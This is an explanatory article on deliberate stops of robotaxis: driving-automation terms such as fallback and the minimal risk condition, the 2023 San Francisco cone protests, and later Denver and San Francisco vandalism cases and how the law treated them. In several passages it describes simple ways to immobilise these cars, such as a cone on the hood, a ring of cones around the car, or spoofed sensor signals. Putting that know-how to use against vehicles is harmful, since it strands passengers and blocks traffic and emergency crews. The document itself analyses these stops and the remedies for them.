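# Physical Tampering That Makes Driverless Cars Stop

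## How a driverless car decides to stop

A driverless car is a road vehicle in which an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all of the driving within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, which carries passengers around part of a city with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reported in February that it had 3,000 vehicles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

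A driverless car's software stops the car when it cannot establish that continuing is safe. This is usually the right thing to do, but people outside the car can create the conditions that trigger a stop. Protesters in San Francisco did so in 2023 by placing traffic cones on the hoods of robotaxis, and security researchers have done it with signals that mislead the sensors. A forced stop is one that an outsider causes on purpose. How much harm it does and what would prevent it depend a good deal on what the car was doing when it stopped, and an observer can tell very little about that from a parked robotaxi with its hazard lights on.

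### One trip, from the sensors to the brakes

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, published by the engineers' association SAE International. J3016 defines terms, and its use is voluntary. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A robotaxi is Level 4, which means it does all the driving, including dealing with its own failures, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the streets, weather, hours and other conditions its makers designed it for.

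A passenger names a destination, and the operator's software assigns a car and plans the route. J3016 classes these choices as strategic and excludes them from the "dynamic driving task", which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others.

The car senses the road with cameras, radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects around the car, with the position, type and motion of each. A separate program, the planner, uses the list to work out a path and speed that keep the car clear of those objects. Control software then converts the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

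The planner uses only the list of objects that the perception system produces. If the list includes a pedestrian, the planner brakes the car, whether or not anyone is there.

If the car comes upon unannounced roadworks and the planner finds no way round them, a person becomes involved in the trip for the first time. J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives an automated driving system when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. Roadworks are one of its two examples. The assistant supplies a new path and the car drives it. In the other example, the car stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

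In both cases the car still does the driving. J3016 uses the term remote driving only when a person steers, brakes or accelerates from afar in real time. Companies differ on whether their remote staff can do this. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, says that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use remote operators who can drive. It compares Waymo's arrangement to air traffic control, with the car evaluating each piece of advice before it acts. This check is meant to guard against bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) questioned seven American companies, and all of them claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The senator's office thinks that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on the claim.

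Waymo had about 70 of these assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars in its fleet, though not every car is on the road at once. So few assistants can support the fleet only if requests for help are rare and short. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report, only one group of assistants, the Event Response Team in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. When advice is not enough, Waymo sends someone to retrieve the car by freeing it or driving it away.

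### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Roadworks leave the car in working order, but sometimes the car itself can no longer drive as intended because a part has failed or conditions have moved outside its operational design domain. The system's response is called its fallback. J3016 also defines fallback for a human user, who may take over and continue driving. A robotaxi has no such user, so at Level 4 the fallback is for the automated driving system to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

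J3016 defines that condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that makes a crash less likely when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". Either a human user or the automated driving system may bring the car to this condition. If the system does so, the fallback ends when the car reaches it. The April 2021 edition appears to be current. Its ISO/SAE counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is listed as "to be revised".

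To reach the minimal risk condition, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on these manoeuvres, defines one as a manoeuvre that the automated driving system performs during fallback to reach that condition. J3016 has no entry for the term, but the ISO definition is consistent with J3016.

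- The manoeuvre is a last resort. The system starts it only when it cannot continue driving, and a temporary stop within the operational design domain does not count as one.
- Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal by itself.
- The aim is to stop in the safest achievable way, which is usually not the quickest. Emergency braking for an obstacle is a separate function that runs in parallel.
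- The manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for instance by ending in a live lane.

The ISO standard sets out fairly carefully how a car should make its last-resort stop, from start to finish, but it doesn't cover the decision to begin one. There are many possible triggers, and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. Anyone who wants to force a stop tries to set off one of those triggers.

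J3016 separately covers failures so severe that the automated driving system itself stops working, for example because the backup power has also failed. The rest of the vehicle may still bring the car to a stop in its path. This is a failure mitigation strategy, and strictly speaking the car has not reached a minimal risk condition.

The white paper "Safety First for Automated Driving", written by a dozen car makers and suppliers, defines "minimal risk condition" more broadly, to include degraded operation and a takeover by the vehicle operator. The passage appears in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Safety and Security in Automated Driving*, which also notes that the white paper lists an emergency stop among its "minimal risk" manoeuvres. A car driving at reduced speed with a faulty sensor could already be in a minimal risk condition by the white paper's definition, whereas J3016 would class it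 as in "limp-home mode" and still performing its fallback. The narrower J3016 definition is more useful for forced stops, because a car that is still moving has not yet blocked the road. UN drafters have been moving to a different phrase. One proposed change to the global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

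### Where the car ends up

Some minimal risk conditions leave the car in a much better place than others. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises draft guidance for the UN rules, lists the possible end states as stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, or driving to the nearest parking spot. In each, the car is fully stopped with the parking brake on. J3016 also allows for a car that drives itself back to the depot.

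The choice between them depends mainly on how much of the car still works. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, sorts the outcomes into two groups. If the car can still steer, brake, move under power and detect its surroundings well enough, it should leave the driving lane and park. If it cannot, or if the road gives it nowhere to go, it should make a controlled stop in its path. Parking is preferred, but traffic can prevent it, as when a car running on backup power gets stuck in a jam and exhausts the reserve before it reaches the side of the road. The choice also depends on the kind of service. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary, suggests a gentle stop on the hard shoulder for a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, and an immediate halt for a slow urban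 shuttle with damaged forward LiDAR. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* makes the general case for varying the response, with a hierarchy of conditions to match different degrees of damage.

In a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes on automated driving, considers whether a stop in a live traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition. He objects that J3016 makes this condition depend on what the system can do. A badly designed system that can only stop in its lane would always reach its minimal risk condition, and would qualify as Level 4 for doing so. He proposes two terms instead. The attainable condition is the best that the car can do, given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The expected condition is the best that the vehicle and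 the road allow, ignoring any limits in the driving system.

When a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car stops in its lane, the attainable and expected conditions are the same, because no driver could have done better. The same is true when a blizzard closes a narrow road. The two conditions differ when the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It stops where it is because it cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, though the shoulder may be empty and the wheels may still turn. On Smith's account, the car has failed even though it did the best it could.

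A person who covers or blinds a sensor deliberately reproduces the effect of the deer strike. The car may do exactly what its designers intended and still stop in a live lane a few metres from an empty kerb. Smith concedes that his scheme is difficult to apply because nobody can draw a clean line between the driving system and the rest of the car, and he asks on which side a brake actuator would fall. The line is clear enough for sensors, though.

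### Four stops that look alike

From the pavement, all one sees is a car that is not moving. At least four different things may be going on inside it.

| Stop | What sets it off | State of the driving system | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an obstacle | Something stands in the car's path | Normal operation | The obstacle moves |
| No path found | The planner rejects every way forward | In working order, but unable to go on alone | A new path or an answer from remote assistance, or a change in the street |
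| Fallback after a fault | A sensor or another part fails | In a minimal risk condition | Action by the operator, since the system cannot resume by itself once the manoeuvre has begun |
| Hold for staff | A crash, an emergency or a company rule | Often able to drive, but without permission to | Staff clear the car or retrieve it |

The categories in the table overlap. A car waiting behind a delivery van is operating normally, but if the van stays, the wait eventually becomes a planning problem and then a request for help. The sources also classify blocked roads differently. J3016 uses an impassable construction site as an example of remote assistance, after which the trip continues. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium treats a blocked road with no usable shoulder as a reason for a minimal risk condition, in which the car waits until someone clears the obstruction or the fleet operator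 deals with it. Two companies could therefore record different events even if their cars responded identically to the same fallen tree.

A hold is the hardest of the four to define, because it comes from the operator's procedures and not from the state of the car. After a crash, for example, nobody wants the car to drive off, even if its sensors are fine. The consortium describes a related case in which a passenger presses an emergency stop button, perhaps because of a fire in the cabin. The resulting stop is neither fallback nor a minimal risk condition, since the system had no trouble driving.

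Press reports seldom distinguish between these cases. They usually say "disabled", which could describe all four rows of the table. The cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because the facts are in the operator's logs and a bystander can't tell a car with a dead sensor from one waiting for an answer. The industry has had trouble with its own terms too, and AVSC (2025), an SAE industry group on automated vehicle safety, published a taxonomy of stopped conditions in December 2025 to clarify them. The taxonomy covers both routine and unexpected stops, according to *Stopped in Their Tracks, Understanding ADS-DV Stopped Conditions* (2026), a workshop notice from Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo.

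Each kind of stop calls for a different remedy. Suppose a report says only that a cone on the hood "disabled" a car. The perception system may have taken the cone for an obstacle directly ahead, in which case the car should be able to leave as soon as the cone is lifted off, and software that recognises a cone on the hood might prevent the stop altogether. Or the cone may have blocked a sensor and triggered a fallback. Removing it may then not be enough, and the remedy lies in redundant sensors and in the rules for leaving a minimal risk condition. Or the car may have been able to drive on, but the company held it until someone had inspected it, which is a matter of staffing and policy. The word "disabled" doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also tends to suggest damage, though in two of the three the car would be in perfect working order.

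### Three ways to force a stop

Tampering means touching the car or putting something on it, as with the cone. Obstruction means placing an object, a vehicle or a person around or in front of the car without touching it. Sensor spoofing means sending or reflecting signals so that a sensor detects something that is not there or misses something that is. All three are forms of denial of service, an attack that stops a system from doing its job without taking control of it.

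Obstruction, tampering and spoofing differ in the skill and access they require. Obstruction takes no skill or equipment, and it has always worked on human drivers too, although they can get out and confront the person blocking them. Tampering requires someone to reach the car, so it mostly happens to cars that have already slowed or stopped. Spoofing works from a distance but requires technical knowledge, and a passer-by may not notice anything unusual.

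None of these methods lets an outsider drive the car. Under a note in J3016, a person who merely creates conditions that the car senses is not a remote driver. One of its examples is a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. The note was not written with tampering in mind, but read literally it also covers someone who puts a cone on a hood, since that person too changes what the car does by changing what it senses. Passengers may have an emergency stop designed for them. People on the pavement have no such control, but in practice they can stop the car in several ways.

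### False triggers and true ones

Sorting by method leaves out something that matters more for the remedy, namely whether what the car has registered is correct.

Spoofing is a clear case of a false trigger. The perception system lists an obstacle and the planner brakes for it, although the road is empty. A second sensor that does not register the phantom, or software that recognises the signal as an attack, may prevent a crash without preventing the stop. The consortium's list of reasons for stopping in the path includes a large-scale conflict among redundant sensors and a security monitor's detection of an attack for which it has no countermeasure. An attacker who fools half of the sensors, or whose attack is detected, could therefore still stop the car. The list dates from 2019 and the consortium called it interim work, so current robotaxis may well handle such conflicts differently. But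 the problem is hard to avoid as long as cars are designed to stop when they are uncertain.

With a true trigger, the car has detected something real, so there is no perception error to correct. If a cone is on the hood or a person is standing in front of the bumper, a perfect perception system would detect it too, and with greater confidence. If a camera is covered, the system correctly registers that its view is blocked. Better sensors would not help in these cases, except that a spare one may make up for the covered camera. The car's response can be changed, but there are reasons for it to be cautious. The object might fall into traffic or hide part of the view, and whoever put it there may still be standing next to the wheels.

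In many cases, the car detects a real object but misjudges it. In J3016's example, an empty bag looks too big to drive over but is not. A car may also wrongly predict that a pedestrian striding towards the kerb will cross. Remote assistance handles such mistakes well because a person can look at the picture and supply the missing judgement. That judgement adds little when there is a cone on the hood. The assistant can see what it is, but J3016 limits them to giving information and advice, so they cannot remove the cone. The operator must then either send someone or let the car drive away with the cone still on the hood.

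## The San Francisco cone protests of 2023

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the hoods of empty robotaxis in San Francisco at night. The cars stopped and stayed where they were. The group used no equipment other than the cones and did not hack the cars.

The cars belonged to Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, owned by General Motors. Waymo had about 100 cars on the city's streets at any given time, and Cruise had 100 by day and 300 by night, according to *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), an article by the American public broadcaster NPR, published by KQED.

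### From bike lanes to robotaxis

Safe Street Rebel campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport, and against all cars. It formed during the pandemic to keep two San Francisco roads closed to traffic, according to Vice's *'Week of Cone'*. Its earlier protests used similar humour. In 2022, members blocked cars parked in bike lanes and held up signs reading "So sorry, just a minute" (Mission Local, 2023). Several members work in the technology industry, and the group says it does not oppose technology itself. One member told Vice that "a car is still a car", whether or not a person drives it.

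The group discovered the cone tactic by accident. A member told Vice that a few of them were out walking one night when they saw a robotaxi with a cone on its hood. The car seemed to be disabled, and they wondered whether somebody had put the cone there to mark a breakdown. They tried a cone on another car, and it worked. A member who spoke to the technology newsletter Disconnect said the discovery happened at Critical Mass, a group bicycle ride. In both accounts, somebody else had placed the first cone, and the group copied the result without knowing how it came about.

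The group announced a "Week of Cone" on 5 July 2023 with a short video inviting the public to join in. SFist (2023), a local news site, was sceptical at first, because the clips in the video lasted only two or three seconds and did not really prove that the trick worked. But the video spread quickly. One copy drew more than three million views in two days, and some 35 media outlets asked for interviews. The original disappeared from TikTok. The group said TikTok had deleted it, and TikTok did not answer questions from Taylor (2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*).

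### The regulator's vote

Safe Street Rebel timed the week to lead up to 13 July, when the California Public Utilities Commission, a state body that licenses passenger services, was due to vote on new permits for both companies. The commission postponed the vote to 10 August. The group called the delay "a sign that our campaign is working", though nothing the commission published supports that.

The decision allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any time. The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023) shows that both companies could already carry passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour with no safety driver, provided that the rides were free. Cruise could also charge for driverless rides in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., while Waymo could charge only with a safety driver on board. Reporters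 often misdescribed the decision as permission for robotaxis to run around the clock, and Vice had to correct its own story, which had said that the vote would authorise a larger fleet.

The commission approved both permits by three votes to one. *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the companies qualified because each had complied with the commission's general rules for passenger carriers, which include basic safety and insurance requirements, and had submitted an adequate plan for protecting its passengers. These requirements mostly concern people inside the car, whereas Safe Street Rebel was complaining mainly on behalf of people outside it, such as bus riders, cyclists and anyone waiting for a fire engine. A company could apparently meet the requirements without addressing those complaints.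 John Reynolds, one of the commissioners, said he believed in the technology's potential to make roads safer, but conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to compare robotaxis with human drivers.

There is little evidence that the cones affected this outcome. In July, SFist had guessed that the robotaxis' record of blocking traffic and emergency crews might have more influence than the cones.

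That record got worse within weeks. *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones* (Kerr, NPR) lists a driverless car that sank into wet cement, nearly a dozen others that blocked streets after a concert, and a Cruise car that collided with a fire truck while carrying a passenger. After the collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its fleet. "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are," one organiser told NPR in August. In October officials suspended Cruise's licence after an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, left in November, according to *GM boss Mary Barra's high-tech bet unraveling after Kyle Vogt departs* (Hetzner, 2023). The protesters had wanted fewer robotaxis in San Francisco, and that accident, rather than their protest,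 temporarily brought this about.

### What the reporters saw

Yujie Zhou of Mission Local went out with four members of the group on the evening of 8 July, the fourth night of the campaign. They met at about 9:30 p.m. The first car they saw was too far away to reach, but within 45 minutes they had put cones on a Waymo and a Cruise, which both stopped in the middle of the same street. At 10:40 p.m. they stopped a second Cruise at another corner, and at 11 p.m. they went home. Members told Zhou that company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

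The NPR article that KQED carried describes two masked people running up to a driverless car and setting a cone on its hood. The lights on the side of the car "burst on" and began to flash orange, and the car did not move. Kerr's radio report almost certainly describes the same incident, since the protesters exchange the same words as they leave, and it identifies the car as a Waymo.

These two accounts therefore describe the same stop. With Zhou's three, that makes four stops reported at first hand, two by Waymos and two by Cruises. They are enough to dismiss SFist's early doubts, because they show that both companies' cars stopped on ordinary streets for people with no special knowledge or access.

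The group also found its own rules hard to follow on these outings. Members had agreed to leave cars with passengers alone, but the dark windows made it hard to see inside. After a woman in one Waymo swore at them and shouted that she was in there, they agreed to call out "clear" before acting. On Kerr's outing, they ran into an intersection with their cones before noticing that the car had passengers, who were laughing.

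### Why a single cone was enough

As far as anyone has reported, neither Cruise nor Waymo has published the internal reason a cone disabled its cars. NPR asked both companies, and neither answered. Outsiders have offered explanations, three of which are worth taking seriously.

Safe Street Rebel guessed that the cone partly blocks the LiDAR on the roof. The member told Vice that a human driver couldn't drive safely with a cone on the hood either, but could get out and remove it. Schneier (2023) brought the guess to readers in the security field by quoting it in his blog post *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*. The guess is plausible, since a blocked sensor is a familiar reason for fallback, but the people who made it had seen only the outside of the car. A cone on the hood would hide at most part of a roof sensor's view, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that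 view the software needs.

Another explanation is that the sensors work and the cone is an obstacle that never goes away. The Star's column *Yes, many self-driving car opponents are Luddites* (2023) describes the cars as "seemingly paralysed by the obstruction", with nobody inside to knock it off. The cone sits on the front of the car, so the car cannot drive around it. In Mission Local's version, the cars recognise the object as a traffic cone and take it as a sign of an emergency. If that is right, a cardboard box of the same size should work less well, but none of the reporters mentions anyone trying one. The group told Disconnect that it liked cones because they were easy to find and looked striking, so its choice is not evidence of how the software works.

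The remaining possible explanation is that the cars were designed to stop whenever something was wrong with the vehicle. In January 2023, before the protests began, Cruise told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for extended periods as part of their safety design. Under Schneier's post, a commenter named Brad Templeton argued that a cautious young technology ought to behave this way, and that the cone had exposed "a feature" and not a security flaw. He expected the cars to tolerate more strange things in time. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, replied that it was a flaw because anyone could exploit it and the car could not clear its own hood. He also doubted that more tolerance was the answer, because driving with a loose cone on the hood would be dangerous and the car should therefore wait for someone to remove it.

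These are blog comments, but they reflect a real disagreement in which both sides can be right. Templeton judges the stop as a response to an unexplained object, which is a sensible response, while Robinson judges it as something a stranger can cause at will.

A car's behavior after someone removes the cone would help distinguish between the explanations, because only a car that was waiting for an obstacle to clear should simply drive away. The press accounts disagree about what happens. According to the KQED article, the car stays frozen until someone removes the cone. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), it is stuck until a technician arrives to reset it. Government Technology's *Why are people putting traffic cones on self-driving cars in San Francisco?* also mentions a reset by a maintenance worker. None of the reporters describes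 seeing a cone removed.

The reset, if the reports are accurate, favours fallback or a hold. The flashing lights are weak evidence for the same explanations, because a car that is only waiting for a pedestrian has little reason to turn them on. But the outlets don't say how they knew about the reset, and the claim may have come from the protesters. The explanations could also describe successive stages of a single stop, with a wait for an obstacle turning into a hold for staff. In that case it would be slightly wrong to look for a single cause, and a company could honestly deny any one of the explanations taken alone.

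Waymo's spokesperson said that "this understanding of how AVs operate" was "incorrect", but did not give the correct one. She may well have been right if she meant that a cone doesn't blind the LiDAR, but not if she meant that it doesn't stop a Waymo, because reporters saw that happen. Cruise neither confirmed nor denied that the cone worked, but it complained of people "intentionally obstructing vehicles", and SFist asked whether this was an admission.

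### Whether the companies changed anything

There is no public evidence that either company changed how its cars respond to a cone. NPR's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*, which MPR News carried on 26 August 2023, describes members still going out at night and cars still freezing more than seven weeks after the video. Cruise lost its licence two months later, so the question largely stopped applying to it. Waymo kept operating, and people went on using cones after 2023.

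A later post by Waymo (2024) describes its general policy on stops. The car may stop if it determines that this is safest, and it then either resumes by itself or waits for staff to retrieve it. This description would fit almost any stopped car, including one stopped by a cone.

The companies may have had little reason to hurry. Cruise told Vice that the conings had made no significant difference to its service, which is believable given the available numbers. On its best night that week, the group stopped about ten vehicles, or one in forty of the roughly 100 Waymos and 300 Cruises on the road at night. If each stop lasted half an hour, which is a guess, the fleets would have lost five of their 1,600 hours of driving over a four-hour evening, or about 0.3 percent. Any fix would have meant either letting cars drive with things on their hoods or paying for more crews.

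A single stopped car can block an entire lane even if it is only one-fortieth of the fleet, so the figure doesn't measure the effect on traffic.

### The argument over the protest

Safe Street Rebel's first argument was that "we as a city did not consent to this", as a member told Disconnect. Another member described residents to NPR as "unwilling beta testers". The complaint had some basis, since state bodies issued the permits and could overrule the city's fire chief, police chief and transport agency, all of whom had objected to the robotaxis. The member who spoke to Disconnect also pointed out that voters do not elect the utilities commissioners. Manissa Maharawal, an American University professor who has studied San Francisco's protests against the technology industry, told NPR that companies keep testing products on the city with very little input from the people who live there.

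The robotaxis also caused problems without cones. The group had catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders, and the fire department kept its own tally, which included cars that blocked fire engines and ran over hoses. The member who spoke to Disconnect said that broken-down robotaxis blocked buses "basically every night". To hold the companies accountable, the group demanded changes that included unredacted data on safety incidents and some way to cite a robotaxi for a traffic violation, as summarised in Slashdot's *Does 'Coning' Self-Driving Cars Protest Tech Industry Impacts?*. The member compared robotaxis with Uber and Lyft, which had promised regulators less congestion. A 2020 county study found that the two companies had caused most of the new congestion in the city.

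The rules about targets were meant to answer the charge of recklessness. Members were supposed to choose empty cars and avoid bus stops and the middle of intersections, which in their view made the protest "provocative" rather than disruptive. They also said they took no cones marking hazards. A Mission Local reader asked how they could know, since workers often put cones where a hazard is hard to see.

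The companies' strongest argument was about traffic. Cruise said that the stops risked "creating traffic congestion for local residents". San Francisco's transport agency, which had spent months complaining about stalled robotaxis, also said it did not endorse "ANY actions that may increase the number of disabled AVs" on the streets. The protesters objected to cars stopping in the road, but their protest made more cars stop, and a stopped car blocks a bus even when it is empty. The group's best answer is probably that the public attention before the vote justified a few short stops, but the people stuck behind the cars had not consented either.

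Both companies also said that they had driven millions of driverless miles without killing anyone or causing a life-threatening injury, and that their cars were far safer than human drivers. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who also advises technology start-ups, took the same view. Several cyclists wrote to Mission Local that they preferred robotaxis to human drivers and thought Safe Street Rebel had chosen the wrong target. A group of disability advocates had backed Waymo's permit because they expected more independence from it than from ordinary ride-hailing, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). Safe Street Rebel, however, complained that the cars were not wheelchair accessible.

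Waymo's accusation of vandalism was weaker. Vice pointed out that vandalism under California law involves defacing, damaging or destroying property, and asked Waymo how a cone did any of these. Waymo had not replied when Vice published its article. Other offences might have fitted better, and one Mission Local reader suggested the state's rules against tampering with a vehicle. The group admitted that the cones were "more edgy" legally than its earlier actions. When Mission Local published its story, San Francisco's police had not said whether placing the cones was a crime.

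### How far the reports can be trusted

No total exists for the number of cars stopped. KSL TV reported "dozens" in the first two weeks, and NPR reported "dozens" over a few months. Both figures probably come from the group, which had a strong incentive to publicize its successes. Even a careful tally of conings would overstate the number of cars, because members sometimes stopped the same Cruise more than once, as they noticed from the names painted on the cars. These repeats also mean that a coned car could soon be back in service.

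The reports don't include any failed attempts. All four stops that reporters describe succeeded, but if some cars drove on or recovered within a minute, nobody recorded it, and a protest video would probably leave them out. The reports therefore show that a cone could stop either company's car, but not how often it did. The ten-minute figure is the group's recollection of the fastest crews. No reporter timed how long a car stayed stopped or counted the vehicles held up behind it.

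Cruise and Waymo could have known most of this from their logs, which should show when each car stopped, what its perception system detected on the hood, whether a remote assistant looked, and when the car moved again. The companies instead issued public statements, one about vandalism and another about free meals for the hungry.

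## Street cases from 2024 to 2026 and how the law treated them

Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026. By late November the company had linked one man to about 30 incidents in which he threw eggs at its robotaxis and boxed them in with traffic cones. He is in his mid-40s, with a beard and a brown ponytail, and drives a silver Toyota Corolla. Police have photographs and video of him, but nobody has publicly identified him.

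A man in Denver has repeatedly stopped a Corolla in front of a Waymo, placed cones from his trunk around it "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", and then thrown eggs, sometimes from the driver's seat. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) carries the New York Times account, which quotes those words from a police report. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, which draws on the local news site Denverite, reports that he occasionally leaves the cones behind.

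Trapping a Waymo with traffic cones is obstruction, at least until the man's eggs hit the car. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, explains that Waymo's cars treat cones as marking a no-go zone. He also suggests that the man blocks the cars' cameras with the cones, but the quoted parts of the police report don't support that. The sensors apparently work, and the cones are really there. A passenger could move them, but would have to get out in front of the man throwing eggs. None of the press accounts gives the length of a stop.

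A Waymo investigator gave the figure of 30 to a Denver detective, and the company authorised its investigators to report seven of the incidents and pursue charges. Tangermann counts seven eggings in October alone, which are probably the same seven.

At least one car had a passenger, Jeff Hunley, who was riding to the Union Station neighbourhood and filmed the attack on his phone. "I was more shocked than scared," he told the New York Times, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. He felt safe inside and didn't think the man had noticed him.

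The man's motive is unconfirmed because nobody has managed to ask him. His Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, and Lyft competes with Waymo, so several reporters reasonably suspect he had a grievance about lost fares.

### What the eggs cost

Press reports disagree about how much the damage cost Waymo. Tangermann, Jalopnik and Attack of the Fanboy all put the total so far at about $2,000. Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a short summary of a Daily Mail story, gives about $800 per incident for cleaning, rising to $2,000 with downtime and labour.

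These figures are hard to reconcile. Waymo's investigators told police that each attack took a car out of service for professional detailing. At $800 each, 30 attacks would have cost $24,000, and even the seven reported to police would have cost $5,600. The $2,000 total is much better supported, since it appears in separate articles based on Denverite and the New York Times. That is $67 per attack if it covers all 30, or $286 if it covers only the seven. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* puts the cost of cleaning the cars at "up to $2,000", which is consistent with a total.

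### What Denver's prosecutors would have to prove

Deputy District Attorney Philip Reinert turned down Waymo's request for charges and called the dispute a civil matter. Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the office, told the Denver Post, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a ..."

The Colorado offence closest to vandalism is criminal mischief. Jason Dunn, a former US Attorney for Colorado, said prosecutors must show that the man knowingly damaged someone else's property, and that the cost of repairs matters a lot. He thought Waymo's losses probably met the threshold, according to Head Topics.

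It would be hard to argue that anyone throws 30 rounds of eggs by accident, so the dispute is about what counts as "damage". Egg washes off, and no report mentions a permanent mark on any of the cars. But Waymo had to pay someone to clean them before they could carry passengers again. If that doesn't count as damage, an owner who cleans a car promptly has a weaker legal case than one who lets the egg ruin the paint.

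Even if Dunn is right, the offence might be minor. Colorado grades criminal mischief by the value of the damage done in a single criminal episode. Eggings on different days would probably count as separate episodes, so prosecutors might have only a series of very small cases against the man, rather than one case for $2,000 of damage.

Jablow later retreated from "no damage", telling Denverite that his office was "collecting evidence regarding potential damage to the vehicles" and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to make the man stop. The City Attorney prosecutes breaches of Denver's own ordinances, so the man may get a municipal citation instead of a state charge. When Stumpf wrote on 3 December, prosecutors had not charged him but officials were still considering whether they could, so headlines saying he had got away with it were premature.

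### The San Francisco charges of 2025

San Francisco's prosecutors had a much easier case in August 2025, when they charged a 45-year-old man named Walker Reed Quinn over four incidents involving Waymo cars. Silicon Valley Daily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025) carries the allegations as the San Francisco District Attorney published them:

- On the morning of 4 July, Quinn dived onto the hood of a Waymo and put a cone on the dome that houses its sensors.
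- On 29 July, he damaged one car's tyres and side mirror, and less than half an hour later damaged another car's top sensor and windscreen wiper.
- On 11 August, he stomped on the windscreen of a Waymo with a passenger inside until it caved in.

He faces three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage, and one count of vandalism below $400 by someone with an earlier vandalism conviction. The complaint also alleges that he did all this while on release in other felony cases, one of which involved damage to Waymo. KTVU's *San Francisco man seen stomping on Waymo windshield charged* adds that prosecutors wanted the court to detain him before trial because of the risk to public safety. (CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* gives his first name as Walter.)

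The cone is the only part of the case that resembles a forced stop, and it plays a small role in the charges. Prosecutors did not say which count belongs to which incident, but the cone incident is the only one of the four in which they describe no damage, so it is probably the count for damage below $400. That count still requires some damage, which a man diving onto a hood could easily cause without a cone. The published allegations don't include whether the car stopped or for how long. These charges give little guidance on whether it would be a crime to quietly place a cone on the same dome and walk away.

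An earlier case was even simpler because the cars were damaged. In July 2024 prosecutors charged Ronaile Burton with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos over three days in June. They alleged more than $400 in damage on every count. Footage from the cars' cameras led to her arrest, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Woman tire-slashed 17 robotaxis, prosecutors say. But Waymo was watching* (2024). She pleaded not guilty, and her public defender said she was "in need of help and not jail". The judge held her without bail.

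Denver also has good footage and a car registration, but neither has led to a named suspect. Even if one were named, prosecutors would have to prove damage. A slashed tyre results in a repair bill that nobody disputes, whereas a cone usually causes the operator no more than some lost time.

### Offences that don't require damage

Jablow's reasoning works for criminal mischief, but Colorado has other offences that do not require damage. One is second-degree criminal tampering, which means tampering with another person's property with intent to cause injury, inconvenience or annoyance. The Denver man's intent seems easy to prove, given the purpose of the cones described in the police report. It is more doubtful that surrounding a car with cones counts as "tampering". Throwing eggs at the car fits the word better, and putting a cone on its hood would fit better still.

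California's Vehicle Code makes it an offence to wilfully injure or tamper with a vehicle without the owner's consent. Either act is enough, so tampering presumably doesn't have to cause damage. Tampering seems the most natural charge for putting a cone on a car's hood or sensor. It isn't among the charges announced against Quinn, perhaps because his alleged conduct supported more serious ones.

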